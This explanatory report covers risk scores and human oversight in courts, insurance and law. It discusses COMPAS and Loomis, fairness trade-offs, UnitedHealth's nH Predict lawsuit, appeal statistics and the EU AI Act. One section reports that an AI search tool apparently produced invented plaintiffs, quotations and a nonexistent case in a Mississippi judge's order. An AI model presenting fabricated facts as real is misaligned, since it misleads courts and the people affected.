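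So far, the better-documented problem is that judges reject good advice, at least in the city Angelova and colleagues studied. This is a problem for laws that rely on a human to correct a tool's mistakes. A court could require judges to follow the score, but it would then lose the better decisions of the 10% who improve on it. Training judges to ignore facts that do not predict misconduct seems a better first step, though none of these studies tested it.

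None of these studies measured judges' unaided skill over several years, so they cannot show whether working with scores weakens it. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had received scores since the mid-2000s, so their poor overrides might reflect lost skill, but they might also never have been good at predicting misconduct. Experienced judges did no worse than newer ones, which is evidence against a gradual decline. That evidence is weak because there were only 62 judges and the benefits of general experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

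The Wisconsin trial came closest to the necessary design. For two and a half years, half of the hearings took place without a score, which provided a record of unaided decisions. If the county had kept holding even one hearing in ten without the PSA after January 2020, researchers could now check whether unaided decisions had become worse, ideally by comparing them with decisions in a county that never adopted the tool.

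## COMPAS, an undisclosed formula with unequal errors

The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial could have checked any defendant's PSA score by hand, because the formula is public. Elsewhere in the state, judges were using COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula, to help sentence people. Eric Loomis, a defendant, argued that this was unconstitutional. Two months before the state's highest court ruled on his case, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

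### A sentence and a trade secret

Prosecutors in La Crosse said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and all three were high on a scale of 1 to 10.

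The report also stated that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

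He asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He gave three reasons:

1. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the scores because the developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treated the weights as a trade secret.
2. Defendants have a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS predicts how groups of similar people behave.
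3. The scores took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three. On secrecy, it pointed out that Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. This deals with only part of his complaint, because a defendant who shows that he had eight arrests, not 12, still cannot tell whether the correction should lower his score by three points or leave it unchanged. He also cannot argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

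On the second point, the court accepted that COMPAS can mislead. Someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court expected judges to disregard scores that do not fit the person, as Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to do in about 10% of cases.

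The court said that including sex makes predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women on average. But the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and neither could prove its version because the formula was secret. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, but the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

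### Warnings in place of inspection

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not the deciding factor. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report containing a score must list these limits and should also warn that:

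- the developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it in Wisconsin, and such tools need regular updating
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing

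A judge would find these warnings hard to act on, because they do not show how far, or in which direction, a particular defendant's score might be wrong. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders cannot work out whether a score of 8 should be a 7 or a 5. The limits are also awkward, because a judge's decision to send someone to prison depends heavily on whether that person can live safely in the community.

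In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell which a judge had done. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but nobody can rerun the hearing without the scores to check. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar gap in the evidence in the SCHUFA cases, but presumed that the score had been decisive.

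There is little evidence that judges heed such warnings. Loomis's report already included the most important one, and the judge still cited the scores when ruling out probation. That is only one judge, and the studies of judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review did not test written warnings. The closest evidence comes from the trials in which training on AI did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice, but reliability ratings for each recommendation seemed to help. A standard list of warnings does not include such ratings. It could also lead judges to dismiss accurate scores, which would be harmful if they already reject too much good advice, as the bail research suggests.

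Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would at least show whether they had thought about the warnings, though they would still be discussing a formula they had never seen.

Some checks of COMPAS do not require its formula, such as comparing people's scores with what they later do. New York had made this comparison and found COMPAS satisfactory. Wisconsin adopted it statewide in 2012 and still had no such study four years later. ProPublica's journalists made the same comparison for a county in Florida.

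### Different mistakes for Black and white defendants

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. They treated a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years.

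| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901/3,696 (51%) | 966/2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805/1,795 (45%) | 349/1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532/1,901 (28%) | 461/966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended | 1,369/2,174 (63%) | 505/854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasized the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score.

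In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer Equivant rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was biased. It relied on the last row, which shows that a medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adds that other researchers had compared the groups at each score and found similar reoffending rates, so a 7 meant roughly the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one.

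ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also reported that, among white defendants, reoffenders were 2.2 times as likely as non-reoffenders to have a medium or high score. Among Black defendants they were only 1.6 times as likely, so the score was better at separating reoffenders from non-reoffenders among white defendants. ProPublica went on to claim that white defendants with a medium or high score were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with one, but its own counts show that the Black defendants were more likely to reoffend (63% against 59%).

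### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. The arithmetic relates the base rate of reoffending (*p*), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags (the false-positive rate, or FPR), the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag (the false-negative rate, or FNR) and the share of flagged people who reoffend (the positive predictive value, or PPV).

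In a group of *N* people, they are connected as follows:

1. There are *pN* reoffenders, and the tool flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them.
2. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the total number of flags is *p*(1 − FNR)*N*/PPV.
3. The rest of the flags are false. Their number is the total multiplied by 1 − PPV.
4. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* non-reoffenders gives the false-positive rate:

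FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This is the earlier formula for the share of warnings that are correct, rearranged. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| Base rate | Reoffenders flagged | Non-reoffenders flagged | Calculation | False-positive rate |
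|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 325 of 500 | 217 of 500 | 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 | 43% |
| 40% | 260 of 400 | 173 of 600 | 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65 | 29% |

Lowering the first group's false-positive rate to 29% would create another disparity. If the tool still caught 65% of reoffenders, 69% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second, so the same label would mean different risks. For the reoffending rate among flagged people to be 60% in both groups, the tool would have to miss 57% of reoffenders in the first group, up from 35%.

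The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. It also shrinks as predictions improve. With a PPV of 0.8, the false-positive rates in the example would be 16% and 11%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores not divided into high and low.

In Broward County, the gap in false-positive rates was 21 percentage points, wider than in the example, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%) than of white ones (52%). If it had flagged 72% of both, with the same base rates and PPVs, the gap would have been about 13 points. Under the formula, some imbalance is unavoidable, but its size and which group bears it can vary.

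### What the figures leave open

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap remains. But it does make a medium or high score look less reliable, because with the same error rates, about 52% of the people who received one would have reoffended, not 61%.

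A more basic difficulty is that the records show arrests, not crimes. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* quotes a figure that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, some of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how much more crime one of them commits.

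*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that decision-makers tend to care more about what a label predicts, while the people they assess tend to care more about error rates. The harm from errors also depends on what happens to people with high scores. If judges added a year in prison for every medium or high score, then at the Broward rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a high score instead brought a place in a drug treatment programme that people wanted, a false positive would do much less harm. Chouldechova therefore treats fairness as a social and ethical question that statistics cannot settle.

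### Matching COMPAS with two facts

The secrecy may be harder to defend because simple models that a court could use openly predict about as well as COMPAS. In 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a statistical model that used seven facts about Broward defendants, such as age, sex and criminal record. Their model was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. None of these results is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time in ProPublica's data.

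Dressel and Farid contrasted the two facts their model used with the 137 items that COMPAS collects. Equivant, the developer of COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. It also objected that the researchers had not tested their model on an independent sample. The first objection makes the contrast less striking, but COMPAS still did no better than the simple model.

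Other researchers had reached similar results. In her *Loomis* opinion, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. GCN (2018), a technology publication, describes a set of rules based on age, sex and previous convictions that matched COMPAS and could fit on a business card.

Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, close to COMPAS's accuracy. Holsinger and colleagues objected that the descriptions included only relevant facts, unlike a real case file, and that participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. They also noted that COMPAS's small lead over the participants was statistically significant.

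Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with and without feedback:

| Prediction | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference on the original task, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi probably go too far in attributing the participants' good performance to it. Feedback mattered much more for violent crime, where people without it greatly overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS was 89% accurate on this task, which is no better than predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime.

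In a more informative test, based on ranking, Lin and colleagues gave people fuller descriptions of offenders whom another tool, the LSI-R, had assessed. The half that people considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and a statistical model's contained 80%. Formulas therefore seem to have an advantage when there is more information to weigh.

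Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. According to Scientific American, they argued that people who use these tools at work have more experience than the participants had. But experience without feedback may teach a judge very little about prediction. This argument is about how well people predict, so it does not affect the finding that a two-fact formula can match COMPAS.

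### The case for a published formula

If a few facts predict as well as COMPAS, courts would lose little accuracy by replacing its risk score with a short published formula. Loomis could then have seen how many points his 12 arrests added and how much a correction would change his score. His lawyer could have challenged the weights, and the court would have known how the formula used his sex. Defendants could do little to manipulate their scores even if the formula were published, because they cannot change their age or past convictions.

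A published formula would not make the errors equal. Chicago Policy Review reports that the two-fact model had almost the same racial bias as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a formula that adds points for youth will tend to raise their scores even if it doesn't use race. But if the formula were published, a court could at least debate whether age should count that much.

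A better argument for longer assessments, from Holsinger and colleagues, is that age and past convictions cannot show whether someone is changing. Probation officers also need to know about drug use, work and friends. In studies of tools that track such things, people whose scores fell were less likely to be arrested again. This is a good reason to use a detailed questionnaire when planning treatment, a use Loomis did not challenge. It does not justify keeping the weights secret in a score used at sentencing.

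COMPAS had assessed more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In 2026, its developer still provides only limited documentation. *Loomis* appears to remain good law in Wisconsin, so a judge there may still consider a COMPAS score that the defendant cannot recalculate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017, so the ruling does not bind courts in other states. In Germany, by contrast, anyone can now ask how much weight the main criteria carried in their credit score.

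## Appeals against insurance denials and an error-filled court order

Eric Loomis challenged COMPAS in his state's highest court. Few people go that far, and many never contest an unfavourable decision, so appeal results give a very incomplete picture of how often the original decisions were wrong. Two American cases, one about an insurer's prediction tool and one about a judge's order containing invented facts, show that catching errors depends heavily on who is able to object.

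### A tool that predicts nursing-home stays

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with government money. After a serious illness, members often move from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how many days of care a patient will need.

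In November 2023, the families of two deceased UnitedHealth members sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. Other patients and families later joined the lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to cut off care that patients still needed. The lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

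For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for their own judgement. If it applied to an average, they could have kept one patient longer by discharging another sooner. Either way, following the tool to meet a manager's target would not be automation bias, because staff may do so even when they know the tool is wrong.

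UnitedHealth denies that the tool is used to make coverage decisions. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, who called it a guide to the help a patient may need in the nursing home and afterwards. The spokesperson said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit "has no merit". The two accounts are partly compatible, because a reviewer could apply the official criteria and still treat the predicted date as the default.

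No court has yet decided which account is right. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the claims could succeed.

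Evidence may come from a wide range of internal documents that UnitedHealth must hand over under an order of 9 March 2026. These include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action, which would let them represent other members. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the court had not yet decided whether to allow a class action.

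A win for the plaintiffs might not show that the tool made bad predictions. Their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that members paid premiums for a promised claims review process, that UnitedHealth replaced that process with nH Predict, and that members would have paid less had they known. On this theory, a member could have overpaid even if every decision about their care was correct.

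### Few appeals and many reversals

The best figures on appeals cover Medicare Advantage as a whole, where insurers require prior authorization, or advance permission, before they pay for certain kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The appeal and success rates for 2023 were almost the same, at 11.7% and 81.7%, according to *KFF* (2025), an American Hospital Association news item on an earlier analysis.

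UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate in 2024, at 12.8% of requests, while its competitor Elevance denied 4.2%, according to ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), a summary by an association of osteopathic internists. But Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members. UnitedHealth may require permission for fewer routine treatments, which insurers nearly always approve.

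Denial rates vary more between insurers for nursing-home care. A federal inspector general's report of June 2026 found that the 19 Medicare Advantage organisations it examined denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). The rate ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so some insurers probably refuse care that others would approve. The rates do not show which insurers are right, or how much any tool contributed.

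KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* puts the 2025 denial rate for standard Medicare Advantage requests at 12%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 7.7%, because it comes from a new set of reports by the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In their original complaint against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs claimed that nH Predict had an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. That success rate doesn't establish the overall error rate, since the patients who appealed may have had much stronger cases than those who didn't.

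Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and win 80, and every appeal is decided correctly. The insurer was wrong in those 80 cases, but nobody has examined the 900 denials that patients didn't appeal. The error rate across all 1,000 denials could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

To narrow the range, one would have to know how much more likely people are to appeal a wrong denial than a right one. Call this ratio *k*, and let *W* be the total number of wrong denials:

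1. Patients appealed 80 of the *W* wrong denials, a rate of 80/*W*.
2. They appealed 20 of the 1,000 − *W* right ones, a rate of 20/(1,000 − *W*).
3. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *k* = 4(1,000 − *W*)/*W*.
4. Rearranged, this is *W* = 4,000/(4 + *k*).

| How much likelier an appeal is if the denial is wrong (*k*) | Wrong denials | Wrong denials that nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 889 | 809 |
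| Equally likely | 800 | 720 |
| 4 times | 500 | 420 |
| 16 times | 200 | 120 |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if *k* is 1. It is probably higher, because doctors have more reason to help with an appeal when the medical evidence is strong. But it could be lower among very sick patients, because those who most need care may have the least energy to appeal.

Of the 4.1 million denials nationally in 2024, patients or doctors appealed about 470,000 and won about 380,000. If the results of appeals were correct, between 9% and 98% of denials were wrong, depending on how many of those never appealed were wrong. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a doctor may win an appeal by sending a document that the insurer did not have the first time. In that case, the original denial was reasonable given the information available, although the patient still needed the care. Some failed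 appeals may also have deserved to succeed.

Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those that were appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's office reviewed a random sample of 250 requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but if the same share applied to 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests, and appeals would have left at least 150,000 of those denials in place. The share may have changed since 2019, and it could be quite different for nursing-home stays.

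### Reserving the decision for a clinician

California has tried to prevent wrong denials instead of relying on patients to appeal them. Under SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, insurers may not let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. Any AI tool used in the review must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

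This last requirement addresses a weakness of predictions based on similar patients, which may be accurate on average but miss a complication that slows one patient's recovery. However, federal law generally overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 probably would not protect patients like those in the Minnesota case.

The rule might not settle their dispute even if it applied, because UnitedHealth already says that its tool does not make coverage decisions. A clinician who glances at the predicted discharge date and signs it off complies with the wording of the rule almost as well as one who studies the records and agrees. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know how often clinicians depart from the prediction and whether they are right to do so.

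### An order with plaintiffs who had never sued

The second case began with an error that anyone with the court file could have found. In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, federal district judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes what an appeals court later found in that order:

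- It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them.
- It quoted four phrases from the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it.
- It cited declarations by four people who are not in the record and may not exist.
- It stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

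The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date and removed the first one from public view. When the state asked the court to put the original order back on the record, he refused, calling the errors "clerical" and writing that "[n]o further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

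He gave one in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether AI had played a part. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, which passed it on to the senator, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file, and that the court had then published an early draft by mistake. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

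The letter establishes that a clerk used AI on the draft but doesn't identify which errors the AI produced. The appeals court relied on Wingate's own account of this. Language models often produce false quotations and sources, so Perplexity is the most likely cause of most of the errors, but proving this would require the clerk's prompts and Perplexity's output.

### The checks that failed

It is easier to establish where people could have caught the errors:

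1. The clerk could have compared the draft with the complaint, which lists the plaintiffs, and with the text of the law.
2. Wingate's staff normally put every draft through several reviews, including a check of its citations. This draft skipped them.
3. The order went out in Wingate's name. His letter does not explain how that happened to a draft nobody had reviewed.
4. The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025.

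The surviving citation is the most worrying failure because the court already knew that the draft was unreliable. A busy clerk might trust a fluent summary once, but the court then corrected only the mistakes that the other side had pointed out, and so relied on that side to find them all.

Wingate told the senator that a second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and that staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases should work well against invented ones, because they would not be in the database. It would not expose an invented plaintiff, so the second clerk still has to read the case file.

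Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had the same problem as Wingate. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the order Neals withdrew contained quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). That draft, too, was released before the usual review, and Neals has since put his AI policy in writing, FedScoop reported.

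On 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order, the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating the decision in a case to AI. The office also acknowledged that it did not systematically track cases in which judges had acted over suspected AI use in court filings, so nobody can say how common such errors are. The known errors, like reversed insurance denials, are those that somebody noticed and challenged.

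Neither judge's case shows that AI weakened his legal judgement. Wingate had been a judge for about 40 years, and by his account the failure was that the court published the draft before anyone had exercised any judgement on it.

### What the appeals court put right

Wingate blocked parts of the law again in August 2025, this time with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. At the hearing a year later, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether anyone could be confident that the invented material "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning", according to Legaltech Monitor's *5th Circuit Weighs Reassignment After Judge Used AI to Draft Ruling* (2026).

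On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" in an opinion quoted in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The third judge agreed with the outcome but did not join the rest of the opinion. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

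The invented parties and quotations were in the July order, but the Fifth Circuit vacated the August one. Smith also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, an error that need not involve AI. It would therefore be wrong to blame AI for the loss of the teachers' injunction. But the errors in the first order gave the panel a strong reason to doubt that the second had been prepared carefully, and they clearly contributed to its decision to change the judge.

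The original order was the best evidence in the appeal, and Smith wrote that the court was "lucky" to have it. The court could read it only as an exhibit that the state had attached to a later motion.

### Who could afford to object

Mississippi had the resources to challenge the order. News From The States reported that the state attorney general's office noticed the errors within two days, kept a copy of the order and sent its deputy solicitor general to argue the appeal. The teachers and students also had experienced lawyers, including one from the American Civil Liberties Union. Even so, 15 months passed between the first order and the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

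A patient in a nursing home is in a much weaker position. Filing an appeal with a Medicare Advantage insurer is free, but the patient needs medical records and a doctor's support, and is often too ill to organise either. If a nursing home charges $400 a day (an invented figure), a patient who stays for 30 days after the insurer stops paying risks a $12,000 bill. Even with an 80% chance of winning the appeal, the patient would have a one-in-five chance of owing all of it. A patient who goes home instead avoids the bill but may lose the rehabilitation, and winning later cannot restore the missed weeks.

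Suing takes even longer. William Hull, one of the plaintiffs in the Minnesota case, died while it was pending, and in July 2026 his lawyers asked the court to replace him with the executors of his estate, according to *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026). By then the case had been running for more than two and a half years, and the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth had done anything wrong.

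The errors in the court order were also easier to prove than an insurer's, because Mississippi's lawyers only had to compare the order with documents they already had. A patient may disagree with a discharge date, but would need the tool's prediction and the reviewer's reasons to show that the prediction had determined the reviewer's decision. A successful appeal restores that patient's cover but may not reveal the prediction or the reasons, so the insurer could repeat the mistake with the next patient.

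Random checks would depend less on who has the strength or money to object. In the example of 1,000 denials, a regulator could have independent doctors review 100 of the 900 that nobody appealed. If they found 30 wrong, the estimated total of wrong denials would be 80 + 270 = 350, with a margin of error of about 80, a far narrower range than 80 to 980. Courts could even more easily check a random sample of their own orders for nonexistent cases, including orders against people who had no lawyer to look up the cases.

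## Laws that require a human to review the decision

Random checks can find wrong decisions even when nobody objects. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to require human oversight, in which a competent person monitors a system and can disregard or reverse its output. The EU's AI Act will require this for many credit, court and medical tools. The UK, Colorado and California instead give people some rights to a human review of decisions about them.

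### Why a person should decide

The most common argument for human review is that a person can notice facts the tool lacks, such as a threat described in a police report. The reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the tool overall, but must be good at telling its mistakes from its correct output. Suppose that a share *e* of the tool's recommendations are wrong, and that the reviewer overrides a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *w* of the right ones. If there are only two possible decisions, review reduces errors only if:

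*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*), or *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If a tool errs in 5% of cases, human review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In 10,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones would correct 200 of the tool's 500 errors but add 285 new ones. If the tool erred in 20% of cases, the reviewer would only have to be more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation, so review is most likely to help when the tool is poor.

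The same arithmetic favours reviewing decisions that people contest. If 30% of contested decisions are wrong, the ratio only has to exceed 2.3.

Another argument for requiring human review is that someone must answer for the decision, and a formula cannot be disciplined the way a doctor can when a patient complains. This argument holds even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the tool, provided the reviewer had a real chance to decide differently. It would be unfair, for example, to blame a radiologist for an error that most radiologists would have missed. A hospital can also answer for its tools by compensating patients, so accountability does not always require a person to review each case.

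Institutions may also owe people reasons and a hearing, whether or not these improve accuracy. *Recital 61* of the AI Act states that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a decision if they don't know why a company made it. Giving reasons does not strictly require a human, since American lenders must give them even when a program refused the loan. But a hearing requires a human, at least if it means being heard by someone who could change their mind.

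If reviewers make decisions less accurate, the argument about missing facts fails. The arguments about accountability and a hearing still hold, but anyone who relies on them must accept some extra mistakes. In the example above, that means 85 more wrong decisions in every 10,000.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. It divides them between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, such as banks and hospitals, who use it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

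- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%, but the second check adds little if they tend to miss the same ones. The Act does not require a second person to check credit scores or medical scans.

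The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. The article does not state how to measure competence, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that, in practice, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

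The more general duty in Article 4, which had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI, became weaker in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that companies now only have to support staff in developing this knowledge and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still imposes a stricter duty, but it covers only staff who oversee high-risk systems. Neither article expressly requires a deployer to test whether overseers can still do the work without the tool.

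The third duty is to explain decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, but they are not entitled to a new decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply if other EU law already gives them this right, and AlgoSoc points out that the GDPR often does. It is therefore most useful when a human used a score to help make the decision but did not rely on it strongly.

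### Which tools the Act covers, and when

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on whether a system is on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) or is part of a product that already needs safety approval. The National Law Review notes that medical devices belong to the second group.

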